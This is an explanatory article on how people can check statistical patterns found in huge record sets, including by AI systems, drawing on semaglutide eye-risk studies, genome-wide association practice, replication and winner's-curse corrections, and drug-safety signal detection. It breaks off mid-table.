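# Checking statistical patterns that only AI trained on vast records can detect

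## What makes a pattern impossible for a person to check by hand?

A population-scale pattern is a regularity that shows up only in far more records than a person could read or a small study could gather. Most of the well-studied ones come from medicine, such as a gene variant that slightly raises the risk of a disease or a drug that injures one user in ten thousand. Statisticians have looked for such patterns with ordinary methods for decades, and AI systems trained on hundreds of thousands or millions of records now find more of them. These systems often learn a rule that is spread across the internal numbers of a neural network (a program that adjusts those numbers to fit examples), so nobody can read the rule as a sentence. People normally supervise an AI system by looking at its output and judging whether it is right. They can't check a population-scale pattern this way, partly because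 no one can read enough records to see it.

### A doubled risk that no doctor would notice

Suppose that one person in 10,000 develops a certain eye disease each year, and that a drug raises this to two in 10,000. A doctor with 200 patients on the drug would expect to see about two cases in 50 years, which is longer than most careers, instead of the one expected without the drug. The doctor could not tell which case was the extra one. The doctor would not learn much from seeing no cases either. According to *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*, ruling out a one-in-10,000 event with 95% confidence takes some 30,000 patients without a single case, which this doctor would need 150 years to accumulate.

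Finding the effect means comparing large groups, and how large depends on which mistakes the researchers will tolerate. One mistake is a false positive, a reported pattern that is not real. Chance alone produces some of these, because one group can have more cases by luck. The opposite mistake is to miss an effect that exists, and a study's power is its probability of not missing it. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the usual conventions: a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no effect, and 80% power when there is one. For comparing two proportions, *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, has this approximate formula for the number of people $n$ in each group:

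$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the risks in the two groups, and $\bar p$ is their average. The two $z$ values depend on the tolerated error rates. They are 1.960 for the 5% significance level and 0.842 for 80% power. With risks of 0.0001 and 0.0002, $n$ is about 235,000 people per group, each followed for a year.

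In a year, about 24 of 235,000 people off the drug and about 47 of 235,000 people on it become cases, for a total of about 71. Chance alone shifts the difference between two such counts by about 8, roughly the square root of the total. The real difference of 23 or 24 is 2.8 times that, which is the sum of 1.960 and 0.842. In a smaller study, the difference would be too close to what chance produces.

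A doubled risk is far easier to detect when the event is common. By the calculation in *Statistician expert witnesses*, telling a monthly risk of one in 10 from one in 20 takes 870 patients in total. Detecting a small effect on a rare event takes far more people. If the drug raised the risk by a tenth instead of doubling it, the same formula would give about 16.5 million people per group, nearly three times the population of Denmark.

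Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy for diabetes and obesity, is a close real counterpart to the invented drug. It appears to raise the risk of NAION (non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy), an optic nerve condition that can permanently blind one eye. The European Medicines Agency's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) puts the increase at about twofold, or roughly one additional case per 10,000 person-years (a person-year is one person taking the drug for one year). Clinical trials were too small to show this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 126 randomised trials of semaglutide and related drugs, with 134,253 patients, and found 15 probable cases, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026). Ten were in people on the drugs and five in people on placebo, a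 difference that could easily be due to chance.

National registers had enough people to compare rates of a rare eye condition. In *Once-weekly semaglutide doubles the five-year risk of nonarteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy* (2024), Grauslund, Taha and colleagues followed all 424,152 people with type 2 diabetes in Denmark and found 218 cases of the neuropathy in 1.9 million person-years. The rate was 0.228 per 1,000 person-years on semaglutide and 0.093 off it.

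### What stands in the way of redoing the work

A skilled and attentive eye specialist could read all 218 of those patients' files in a few weeks and still not know whether semaglutide raises the risk. Finding out requires a comparison that consists mostly of people who never developed the condition. Institutions can pool their records to get enough cases, which an individual can't do. Anyone who uses the pooled result is therefore relying on a computed rate rather than on patients they have seen.

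Lack of access is a different obstacle, and people can remove it. Medical records are private, so an outsider cannot rerun the Danish count without permission. But whoever holds the records can give a second team access or run that team's code. *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy* (Cai, Hribar and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question in 14 databases covering 37.1 million adults with type 2 diabetes. The databases share a common format, and the team published its analysis code, so anyone with access to similar records can repeat the analysis or test the effect of changing a step.

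The obstacle most particular to AI is a learned rule too complex to state, and neither access nor a second team removes it. A person can state "semaglutide doubles the risk" in a sentence, but not the pattern inside Delphi-2M, a model that forecasts more than a thousand diseases from a person's medical history, or the pattern inside a network trained on electrical tracings of the heart. A reviewer could have every number in such a network and still be unable to say what rule they represent. A second team could train its own network on the same records and reach the same accuracy with different numbers, but its rule would be unreadable too.

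People can still measure how accurate a rule is when they can't read it. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) point out in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that a learned mapping from inputs to outputs may be opaque even when its accuracy in the population studied is not in doubt. This is reassuring, but much less so outside that population.

### Four claims that sound alike

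"Semaglutide and this eye disease go together" can mean four things: the pattern is in these records, it holds in other people, the drug causes the disease, or acting on the pattern would help. People can easily produce evidence for one of these claims and then conclude another.

For the pattern to be in the records in any interesting sense, it has to be more than luck. The standard measure is the p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no effect and no bias. In the Danish study it was below 0.001, so luck is a poor explanation. (A p-value is not the probability that the pattern is false, as Gan warns, though people often read it that way.)

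Bias, meaning systematic error in how people made or selected the records, is harder to dismiss. For instance, a patient's record can contain a diagnosis code for a disease the patient doesn't have. Cai and colleagues estimated that only 71% of people with at least one code for the eye disease had it. Requiring a second code within 90 days raised this to 88%, but reduced the share of true cases they caught from nearly three quarters to a third. These figures rely on a machine-learning estimate of who had the disease. The Danish team worried that people with diabetic eye damage had more chances to receive a diagnosis because they see eye doctors more often. When the team excluded everyone with such damage, the result barely changed, from 2.19 times the risk to 2.26.

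Checking whether a pattern holds in other people requires new data. Replication means finding the same pattern, in the same direction, in data not used to discover it. The equivalent for a trained model is external validation, where researchers test the finished model, without retraining it, on data from another place or population. They often report the AUC. For a model that predicts illness, this is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random person who fell ill than to a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.8 means the model ranks such pairs correctly four times in five, and 1.0 is perfect.

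Studies of semaglutide have given conflicting results. The first report came from a single specialist centre in Boston and found 4.28 times the risk among people with diabetes. In that group, 8.9% of semaglutide users developed the disease within three years, more than a hundred times the Danish rate, presumably because patients at a specialist eye clinic tend to have eye trouble already. Cai and colleagues found a smaller increase than the Boston study. In US veterans, the risk was 0.29% on semaglutide against 0.13% on another type of diabetes drug over a median of about two years, according to *New-Onset Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy and Initiators of Semaglutide*. But *Beyond efficacy*, a review of this family of drugs, also describes a US military cohort in which semaglutide users with diabetes had about a third of the odds of the comparison group. Taken alone, that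 result would suggest the opposite conclusion. The review still judges the signal real, which seems right given how many of the other studies found an increased risk.

Vast records help least with establishing causation. The main threat is confounding, in which a third factor produces a link between two things when neither causes the other. People on these drugs usually have diabetes, obesity or sleep apnoea, and The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) lists all of these as risk factors for the eye disease in their own right. Grauslund and colleagues adjusted for ten characteristics, which lowered the ratio from 2.57 to 2.19, but they had no data on smoking, blood pressure or body mass index. In the FDA's own study of health records, the result depended on the comparison. The risk was 1.43 times as high as with one class of diabetes drug and 1.19 times as high as with another, and the second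 figure was within the range of chance.

More records do not remove confounding. Suppose a drug's users were a tenth more likely to fall ill because of smoking, not the drug. A study with 16.5 million people per group would detect that difference as reliably as one the drug had caused. Sample-size formulas account only for chance, and Gan's discussion assumes a sample free of major bias and confounding.

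Adjusting for everything in the database is also unsafe. Hernán and colleagues use the example of smoking in pregnancy and infant deaths. Birthweight predicts infant death and is associated with smoking, so an automatic procedure would adjust for it. Among low-weight babies, though, those whose mothers smoked die less often. This is probably because smoking explains their low weight, while the others are small for some other and often worse reason, such as a malformation. Adjusting for birthweight therefore makes smoking look protective. An analyst can't tell from the data alone that birthweight should be left out, and has to know already that smoking lowers it. Hernán and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can quantify the accuracy of a causal inference from observational data.

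Fernández-Loría (2025) argues in *Causal Inference Isn't Special* that causal questions are a special case of prediction, not a separate kind of problem. The analyst learns from known outcomes and generalises to unknown ones, namely the outcomes under a treatment that people did not receive. This is a reasonable description of the modelling, but the difference between causal questions and other predictions still matters a lot for checking. A person can check a forecast that a patient will fall ill by waiting to see whether it comes true, but nobody ever observes what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug.

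Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who receives the drug, so smokers end up in both groups. But trials must also be large enough to detect a rare harm. *Association Between GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and Ischemic Optic Neuropathy* (2026) pools randomised evidence on this family of drugs and reports 2.36 times the odds of the eye disease, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values the data leave plausible) from 0.85 to 6.53. That range runs from slight protection to a sixfold increase. Randomised trials give the best evidence about cause, but such evidence is scarce for rare harms. The regulators' wording reflects this. EMA lists the eye disease as a side effect of semaglutide, while FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026), which covers the whole family of drugs, describes only a "potential increased risk".

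Even if semaglutide does cause the disease, it doesn't follow that people should stop taking it. Taking 10,000 people off the drug for a year would prevent about one case, and all 10,000 would lose its benefits for blood sugar and the heart. Judging that trade-off requires evidence about the benefits as well. A purely predictive model gives even less basis for deciding what to do. Hernán and colleagues point out that a past hospital stay may help to predict death in patients with heart failure, but nobody would suggest keeping such patients out of hospital.

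Someone with full access to the Danish registers could redo the count, find the same 67 cases on semaglutide and 151 off it, and still know nothing about who smoked. Redoing the work, even where it is possible, directly tests only whether the pattern is in these records. A person overseeing an AI system should therefore want tests that a person or a small team could run and understand without repeating the analysis, and that would come out differently if the system's claim were false.

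## How did genetics separate real associations from chance?

Geneticists needed tests like these early, because most of their first findings were wrong. They look for links between a trait, such as height or a disease, and variants, the places in DNA where people differ. The different versions of a variant are called alleles. An allele that contributes to a common disease typically raises the odds of it by roughly 15%, far too little for a doctor to notice. Geneticists have therefore spent two decades working out when to believe an association that appears only in statistics from thousands of people.

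### Why the candidate-gene findings collapsed

Before about 2005, measuring genetic variants was expensive, so researchers chose a "candidate" gene that might affect a disease, measured a few variants in it, and usually compared a few hundred patients with a few hundred healthy people. Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009) report in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies* that most of the associations found this way failed to replicate. They attribute this to small samples, differences in which variants teams measured, and the use of the usual 0.05 threshold, which took no account of how unlikely each association was to begin with.

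*Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), by a working group of the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute, gives the gene DTNBP1 as an example. One team linked DTNBP1 to schizophrenia in Irish families, and other teams then reported confirming the link elsewhere in Europe. But the teams found different risk alleles. If people with the A version of a variant fall ill more often in one study and people with the G version do in the next, the results conflict, even though both teams can truthfully write that DTNBP1 is associated with schizophrenia.

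Further studies did not settle the matter. *Identifying potential risk haplotypes for schizophrenia at DTNBP1* reports that two variants were significantly associated with schizophrenia in 638 families in Sichuan, but in both cases the associated allele was the opposite of the one in the original reports. *Failure to confirm allelic and haplotypic association* reports a test of the original variants in 450 British patients and 450 people without schizophrenia, which found no association.

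Kraft and colleagues call it "moving the goalposts" when a team counts an association with any variant in the gene as confirmation, whichever allele it implicates. A team that tests ten independent variants this way has a 40% chance of "confirming" a false finding, because each variant could pass the 0.05 threshold by luck. If only the original variant and allele count, the chance is 2.5%.

*Genetics of biologically based psychological differences*, a review, reports that in the largest schizophrenia dataset then available, the most-studied candidate genes were no more associated with the disorder than other genes. *Developmental Genes and Regulatory Proteins, Domains of Cognitive Impairment in Schizophrenia* still defends one of these genes, DTNBP1, arguing that large studies focus on diagnosis and symptoms and so may neglect genes that affect patients' thinking. That could be right, but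 it is a different claim from the original one and needs its own replication.

The samples in candidate-gene studies were far too small. In a study of about 480,000 people, the strongest variant for depression raised the odds by about 4%. Detecting that effect with 80% power would take about 34,000 people, even at the 0.05 threshold. In one large group of candidate-gene studies, on how genes interact with people's circumstances, the median sample was 345 people.

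### A million tests

By the mid-2000s, researchers had chips that could read hundreds of thousands of variants at once, so they no longer had to guess which gene mattered. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), they search the whole genome for variants that are more common in people with a given trait. The difficulty is the number of tests. A team that tests a million variants with no link to the disease, and accepts every p-value below 0.05, will report about 50,000 false positives. To keep the chance of even one false positive at about 5%, the team can divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction:

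$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5\times10^{-8}$$

This became the standard threshold, although the original reason for it was partly wrong. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, trace it to a proposal that assumed 100,000 human genes, with five variants per gene and two alleles to test per variant. People have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, but later estimates that counted independent stretches of DNA instead of genes gave close to the same threshold.

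Dudbridge and Gusnanto estimated a significance threshold using data that they knew contained no real associations. They took about 3,000 British people from two general samples, randomly labelled half of them "cases", and tested every variant for a difference between the halves, so any association had to be due to chance. They repeated this 10,000 times, recorded the smallest p-values each time, and worked out the threshold that chance results would pass in only 5% of runs. Extended to the whole genome, this threshold was 7.2×10⁻⁸. *Whole-genome sequencing in 333,100 individuals* used a similar method for height, generating 20 random traits and taking the smallest p-value that any of them produced.

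This method should also work for an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow, because the checker only has to run the system on shuffled data and count the patterns it reports. But the method measures only chance, and measuring bias requires negative controls, which are real pairs of things with no causal link between them.

The threshold makes a large difference to how believable a finding is. Suppose that one variant in 10,000 has a real link to the disease. The odds that a significant result is real are then

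$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times\frac{\text{power}}{\text{threshold}}$$

If about one in 10,000 tested associations is real, then with 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, the odds that a significant result is real are 0.0016 to one, so only about 0.2% of significant results are real. At a threshold of 5×10⁻⁸, the odds are about 1,600 to one, and over 99.9% of significant results are real.

The second calculation is too optimistic because it keeps the power at 80%, while a stricter threshold also rejects more real effects unless the sample grows. Kraft and colleagues calculated the power of an early British diabetes study with 1,924 patients and 2,938 controls. At a threshold of 5×10⁻⁸, the study had a 3.3% chance of detecting an allele found on a fifth of chromosomes if the allele raised the odds of diabetes by 20%, and a 0.02% chance if it raised them by 10%. The table applies these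 figures to a million variants of which 100 are real.

| Threshold | Power | Real links found | False positives expected | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 80 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 5×10⁻⁸ | 80% | 80 | 0.05 | over 99.9% |
| 5×10⁻⁸ | 3.3% | about 3 | 0.05 | 98.5% |
| 5×10⁻⁸ | 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 29% |

An association with a tiny p-value can still be more likely false than true if the study was far too small. Pooling the British study with two others raised the power to detect the 20% effect from 3.3% to 44%, which is why geneticists formed consortia.

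How strict the threshold must be depends on how many candidate variants there are for each real association, not just on how many tests the team ran. Dudbridge and Gusnanto illustrate this with a researcher who picks one variant at random, tests it once and gets a p-value of 0.05. A single test needs no correction, but believing the result would be absurd because there was almost no reason to expect a link. Geneticists can make a decent guess at the number of candidates per real association because the genome contains a limited number of variants. An AI system searching medical records can combine diagnoses, drugs, dates and test results in far more ways, and nobody has an equivalent guess for those combinations.

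Some researchers accept a few false positives in exchange for more real findings. They control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they report. In the usual procedure, a team ranks its p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with rank. With a million tests and a target rate of 5%, the limit is 5×10⁻⁸ for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second, and 5×10⁻⁶ for the hundredth. The team finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, then reports that result and all those ranked before it. Someone who receives 200 such findings should expect up to about ten to be false, without knowing which. The list is useful for choosing what to study next, but much less so for deciding whether to act on a particular finding.

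### What counts as the same finding

The working group wanted to stop researchers from moving the goalposts, so it wrote down what a positive replication requires:

- The new study tests the same variant, or one that people almost always inherit along with it, and finds an effect in the same direction and of similar size.
- The trait is the same or very similar, and the researchers first use the statistical model from the original study.
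- The participants come from a similar population.
- The sample is large enough to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect.
- The data are independent, and preferably not one half of a single study that the team has split in two.

The population matters because a measured variant is often only a marker for a nearby, unmeasured variant that is the actual cause. People in one part of the world may nearly always inherit the two together, while people elsewhere often do not. A real association found in one population can therefore vanish in another.

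Differences in study design can hide a real association too. A British team found a strong link between diabetes and variants in a gene called FTO, but a Scandinavian study, which had matched its patients and controls on body mass index, did not. The variants affect diabetes risk by making people heavier, so the matching had removed the effect. Kraft and colleagues accept explanations like this, but they want researchers to support them with evidence, because someone can always think of a reason why a failed replication doesn't count.

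Kraft and colleagues also foresaw a problem with models that combine dozens or hundreds of variants. These models are so flexible that a significant result in new data may come from different variants than the original result did. They therefore ask researchers to publish the final model in detail, so that others can test that exact model. For an AI system with an unreadable rule, external validation is about the closest available equivalent of testing "the same variant".

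Even a real association usually looks weaker in a second study. Geneticists call this the winner's curse, and it happens because teams report only results that pass a threshold. Suppose that a variant's true effect is four times the typical random error in a study's estimate. To reach the significance threshold of 5×10⁻⁸, the estimate has to be about 5.45 times that error. The team will therefore report the variant only if chance inflates the estimate by at least 36%, which happens about 7% of the time. The average inflation in those cases is 47%. A second team that uses the inflated estimate to choose its sample size will recruit less than half the people it needs.

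Palmer and Pe’er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*, measured how much the winner's curse affects replication. They collected 100 papers on traits such as height and blood pressure, which reported attempts to replicate 1,652 associations. If the original effect sizes had been accurate, about 91% should have replicated at the 0.05 threshold, but only 48% did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the expected figure to 54%. The rest of the gap came from papers that tested people of a different ancestry or overstated the size of the replication sample. In the 39 papers with neither problem, Palmer and Pe’er predicted 458 replications and counted 457.

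This is good evidence that the methods work when researchers follow them, but it covers only a minority of the field. Most of the 332 studies Palmer and Pe'er started with did not provide enough information to check. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, also conclude that the winner's curse alone often cannot explain failed replications.

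A team without a second sample can shrink its estimates statistically. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023) compared several methods for doing this from a study's summary results in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*. The most widely used methods, which correct each significant variant separately, tended to perform poorly. Methods that use the whole set of results, including variants that missed the significance threshold, generally did better. An overseer could similarly ask an AI system for all the patterns it tested, not only the ones it reports.

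### How test data wear out

Setting aside some data for a final test works only if those data have not influenced the analysis. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random characteristics and a random label. They used half of the records for training and half for testing. A simulated analyst found characteristics that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that also correlated in the test data, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. No classifier can be expected to predict random labels with more than 50% accuracy on new data, but this one scored over 63% on the test set.

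The analyst used the held-out data to choose characteristics, then measured accuracy on the same data. Some of the chosen characteristics matched that data only by luck, so the final score overstated the accuracy.

Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program between the analyst and the test set. When a result is about the same in the training and test data, the program reports only that they agree. When they differ, it gives the test result with random noise added. Each answer reveals so little about the test set that the analyst can keep using it for a very large number of questions, as long as only a limited number of them reveal a disagreement.

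The same problem arises when many teams use one public dataset, because each team corrects only for its own tests. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which a hundred successive tests on data with no real effects almost always produced at least one false positive. One remedy is to give the dataset a fixed error budget of 0.05 and let each test use half of what remains. The threshold is then 0.025 for the first test and about 0.00005 for the tenth, so later tests need much stronger evidence, however good the question. Thompson and colleagues conclude that a field cannot have unrestricted access to data, no penalty for sharing them and a stable rate of false positives all at once.

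It is not clear how often this does damage in practice. *OpenML*, a review of a platform for sharing machine-learning datasets, says that heavy reuse might cause this kind of error but that there are no known documented cases. Comparing a few finished models on a shared test set is much milder than searching through 10,000 characteristics. An AI system could do such a search in an afternoon, though, and might leave no record of how many patterns it tried. The simplest protection is for someone else to hold test data that the system has never had access to.

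### Errors that replicate

Replication guards against chance and against errors specific to one study. It protects much less against a bias that both studies share, and genetic research on height provided a prominent example of this.

Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans, and in the 2010s several teams reported that natural selection had helped cause the difference. They added up the small effects of many height variants into a "polygenic score" and found that scores rose from south to north by more than random drift would explain. According to *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics*, most of these teams took their effect sizes from GIANT, a consortium that had pooled 79 height studies.

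Pooling people from different parts of Europe creates a risk of confounding by ancestry, which geneticists call population stratification. If northerners are taller partly because of their diet, any allele more common in the north will look as if it adds a little height. Researchers have standard corrections for this, and the remaining error is usually too small to matter for one variant. A score that combines thousands of variants is more vulnerable, because the remaining errors can all be in the same direction. Suppose the bias in each estimate is a twentieth of its random error. Averaging 10,000 independent variants shrinks the random error a hundredfold but leaves the bias unchanged, making it five times as large as the random error.

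Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019) re-estimated the effects of genetic variants on height in one large study, using UK Biobank, a health database of about half a million British volunteers. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* reports that the signs of selection became much weaker or disappeared. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019) also attributed the earlier result to uncorrected stratification, in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*. Earlier replications had not exposed the problem, and Berg and colleagues warn that the standard corrections may not be good enough for analyses that add up many variants.

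Comparing siblings avoids most of the problem. Brothers and sisters have the same parents, so they share the same ancestry, and chance decides which of a parent's two alleles each child inherits, much as it assigns treatment in a randomised trial. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) compared the estimated effects of genetic variants on height with a measure of natural selection over the past 2,000 years. The correlation was 0.022 with ordinary estimates and 0.012 with estimates from siblings (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020). Some selection for height may therefore be real, but the evidence no longer supports the earlier claim of strong selection.

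The sibling comparison helped reveal the mistake because ancestry could not affect it in the same way. More data of the original kind would not have done so. This complicates the working group's advice to replicate in similar populations. Similarity makes a failure easier to interpret, but it also makes the two studies more likely to share a bias. Kraft and colleagues likewise note that the "inexactness" of a replication is part of what makes it convincing. It makes sense to start with a similar population and then try a design with different weaknesses.

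An association produced by faulty measurement can also pass a test on new people. In July 2010, Paola Sebastiani, Thomas Perls and colleagues published *Genetic signatures of exceptional longevity in humans* in *Science*. Their model used 150 genetic variants to distinguish centenarians from other people, and it was 77% accurate in a separate group from the one used to build it. Other geneticists soon pointed out that the team had read the DNA with more than one type of chip, and in different proportions for centenarians and controls. One type misread some variants, so its errors looked like genetic features of the very old. Testing the separate group did not reveal this, presumably because its data had the same flaw.

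The team retracted the paper in 2011, citing errors in the chip and inadequate quality control, and published a corrected analysis elsewhere in 2012. The working group had already recommended in 2007 that researchers re-measure a selection of their notable variants with a second technology. A small laboratory can do this check because it involves few variants and does not require understanding or repeating the rest of the analysis.

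### When there is no second biobank

The first GWAS, in 2005, had 96 patients and 50 controls. By 2018, one study had more than a million participants. Huffman (2018), in *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication*, points out that this growth makes the 2007 criteria hard to meet. Every other dataset may be too small to test a finding from the largest one.

Huffman compares two teams that looked for genetic variants affecting heart rate during and after exercise. Both used UK Biobank, and no other genetic dataset of reasonable size included the same exercise test. One team used all its data, about 59,000 people, for discovery and offered no replication. The other used about 40,000 people for discovery and 27,000 for replication. Only half of the associations that were significant in the second team's full sample were also significant in its discovery group. Many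 of the others never reached replication, including two that the first team also found and that earlier researchers had linked to resting heart rate in separate data.

Splitting the data therefore greatly reduced statistical power without making the two parts truly independent. UK Biobank's staff had collected and processed all the records together, so any systematic error would appear in both.

Huffman suggests an "interim silver standard" for common variants while researchers wait for suitable samples. They would look for associations with related traits and laboratory evidence that the variant affects a nearby gene. Rare variants would need more caution. The weakness of this proposal is that researchers also used biological plausibility to justify studying candidate genes. The working group had warned that the temptation to invent a credible story after seeing the result "can be quite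 strong".

Biological evidence is somewhat informative when researchers decide in advance what to count. Palmer and Pe’er looked at 998 associations that teams had tried to replicate. In 29 of them the variant changed a protein, compared with about six expected by chance. These variants accounted for 2.9% of all the associations and 5.2% of those that passed a strict replication test. This supports the methods as a whole but provides little evidence about any one association, since about 95% of those that passed did not involve a protein change.

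For common diseases, a second sample is now easier to find. UK Biobank, FinnGen in Finland, and the Million Veteran Program and All of Us in the United States each have genetic data on hundreds of thousands of people, so a team can discover an association in one and test it in another. But teams looking for the smallest effects often pool all the data, which again leaves no second sample. In January 2025, the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium published a depression study in the journal *Cell* with 688,808 patients and 4.4 million controls from 29 countries. It reported 697 associations, but no comparable dataset remains to test them. As other evidence, the consortium reported that the associations clustered around genes active in brain cells and around the targets of antidepressants, and that scores built from them predicted depression in people of several ancestries.

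Kraft and colleagues had already argued in 2009 that pooled studies can meet the need for replication if separate teams ran them and the combined evidence is strong and consistent. This seems reasonable for depression, where the contributing studies recruited different people in different ways, but it doesn't apply to an unusual trait that only one biobank has measured.

### When an AI fills in the trait

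Scans and specialist tests are expensive, so most participants in a biobank often lack the measurement a researcher wants. Researchers increasingly train a model on the participants who have the measurement, predict the value for everyone else, and run a GWAS on the predictions. This can multiply the sample size, but it can also produce false associations that pass every test described so far.

Suppose a model predicts diabetes mainly from body weight. A variant that affects weight but not diabetes will then appear to be a diabetes variant, because people who carry it get higher predictions. Adding participants only makes the p-value smaller, and the association will replicate in a second biobank if researchers there use the same model. Miao, Wu and colleagues report in *Valid inference for machine learning-assisted genome-wide association studies* (2024) that the risk of such false positives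 is pervasive.

Their correction requires three estimates of each variant's effect. One is the effect on the real trait among people who have the measurement. The other two are its effects on the model's predictions, among people with the measurement and among people without it. The corrected effect is

$$\hat\beta = \hat\beta_{\text{real, measured}} + w\left(\hat\beta_{\text{predicted, unmeasured}} - \hat\beta_{\text{predicted, measured}}\right)$$

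where the weight $w$ depends on how well the model predicts. If the weight-related variant raises predicted diabetes by the same amount in both groups, the two terms in brackets cancel, and only its effect on real diabetes remains, which is zero. When the model is good, the large unmeasured group makes the estimate more precise. When it is bad, $w$ is close to zero and the researchers are left with roughly what the real measurements alone would have given them. McCaw, Gao and colleagues (2024) take a related approach in *Synthetic surrogates improve power for genome-wide association studies of partially missing phenotypes in population biobanks*. They analyse the real and predicted traits together and never treat a prediction as if it were a measurement.

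Both methods can be used without understanding or trusting the model, but they need real measurements from some participants. Those participants must resemble the rest after the analysis adjusts for known differences, which is a substantial assumption because volunteers who return for a scan tend to be healthier than those who don't.

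## How does drug safety turn a statistical signal into an accepted side effect?

Like geneticists, drug regulators test far more possible links than could be real, but they start from much poorer data. A biobank measures all its participants in roughly the same way, whereas unexpected side effects usually first appear in voluntary reports from doctors and patients who suspect a drug has done harm. These reports leave out people who took the drug and stayed well. Regulators therefore treat a pattern in them only as a signal, a statistical hint strong enough to investigate. Specialists read the individual cases behind it, researchers compare rates in health records, and the regulator then decides whether to add a warning, restrict the drug or take it off the market.

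RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus in infants, went through this process in little more than a year. Jablonowski (2026), a researcher at the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, recounted its history in written testimony to the US Senate. Before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants on placebo had developed intussusception, a life-threatening bowel obstruction. That difference could easily have been chance, and the FDA approved the vaccine in August 1998. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the US database of reported harms after vaccination, then received more reports of intussusception than expected. Investigators in several states found 20 to 30 times the expected risk in the two weeks after the first dose, and the vaccine was off the market by October 1999.

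### Screening the reports

The World Health Organization's database received more than 2.7 million new reports in 2019, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). Nobody can read them all, so software selects the drug-event pairs that people look at first. It searches for disproportionality, meaning that a drug and an event appear together in reports more often than expected from the rest of the database.

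Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 reports for a drug name a particular event, against 1,000 of the 200,000 reports for all other drugs.

| | Reports naming the event | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | $a$ = 20 | $b$ = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | $c$ = 1,000 | $d$ = 199,000 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of the reports for other drugs:

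$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{0.02}{0.005} = 4$$

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds instead of shares:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc} \approx 4.06$$

The two are close when the event makes up a small share of the reports. If the drug had no connection with the event, and people reported everything evenly, about 5 of the drug's 1,000 reports would name the event.

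*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of these methods, gives the usual rules for raising an alert. One requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. Another requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from what chance would produce) of at least 4. The drug in the table easily meets both, with a confidence interval for the ROR from 2.6 to 6.4 and a chi-square of about 41.

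Small counts make these ratios erratic. If the database predicts 0.01 reports of some combination and one arrives, the ratio is 100, and a database with thousands of drugs and thousands of events will contain many such coincidences. Bayesian methods temper them. They start from the assumption that most pairs have a ratio near 1, and move away from it only as reports accumulate. In a simple version, analysts add a half to both counts:

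$$\text{shrunken ratio} = \frac{\text{observed} + \tfrac12}{\text{expected} + \tfrac12}$$

A ratio of 4 shrinks to 2 if it comes from one report where 0.25 were expected, and to 3.7 if it comes from 20 reports where 5 were expected. It hardly shrinks at all if it comes from 2,000 reports where 500 were expected. The single report's ratio of 100 shrinks to 2.9. The WHO's monitoring centre in Uppsala uses the logarithm of a shrunken ratio like this, which it calls the information component.

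The FDA's method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the spread of ratios across the whole database to estimate how much shrinkage to apply, rather than fixing the amount in advance. The better corrections for the winner's curse similarly use all of a study's results. The usual rule is to raise an alert when the lower end of a 90% interval for the shrunken ratio reaches 2.

### What moves the ratio when the risk stays the same

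Shrinkage deals with chance, but not with the larger problem that the reports don't measure risk. Twenty reports could come from 10,000 users or from 10 million, and no formula can turn the reports into a rate without knowing how many people took the drug. A PRR of 4 means the event's share of the drug's reports is four times its share of reports for other drugs, and those shares depend on what people decide to report. The table below keeps the drug's true risk constant and changes only people's behaviour.

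| What changes | Reports for the drug that name the event | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 1,000 | 4.0 |
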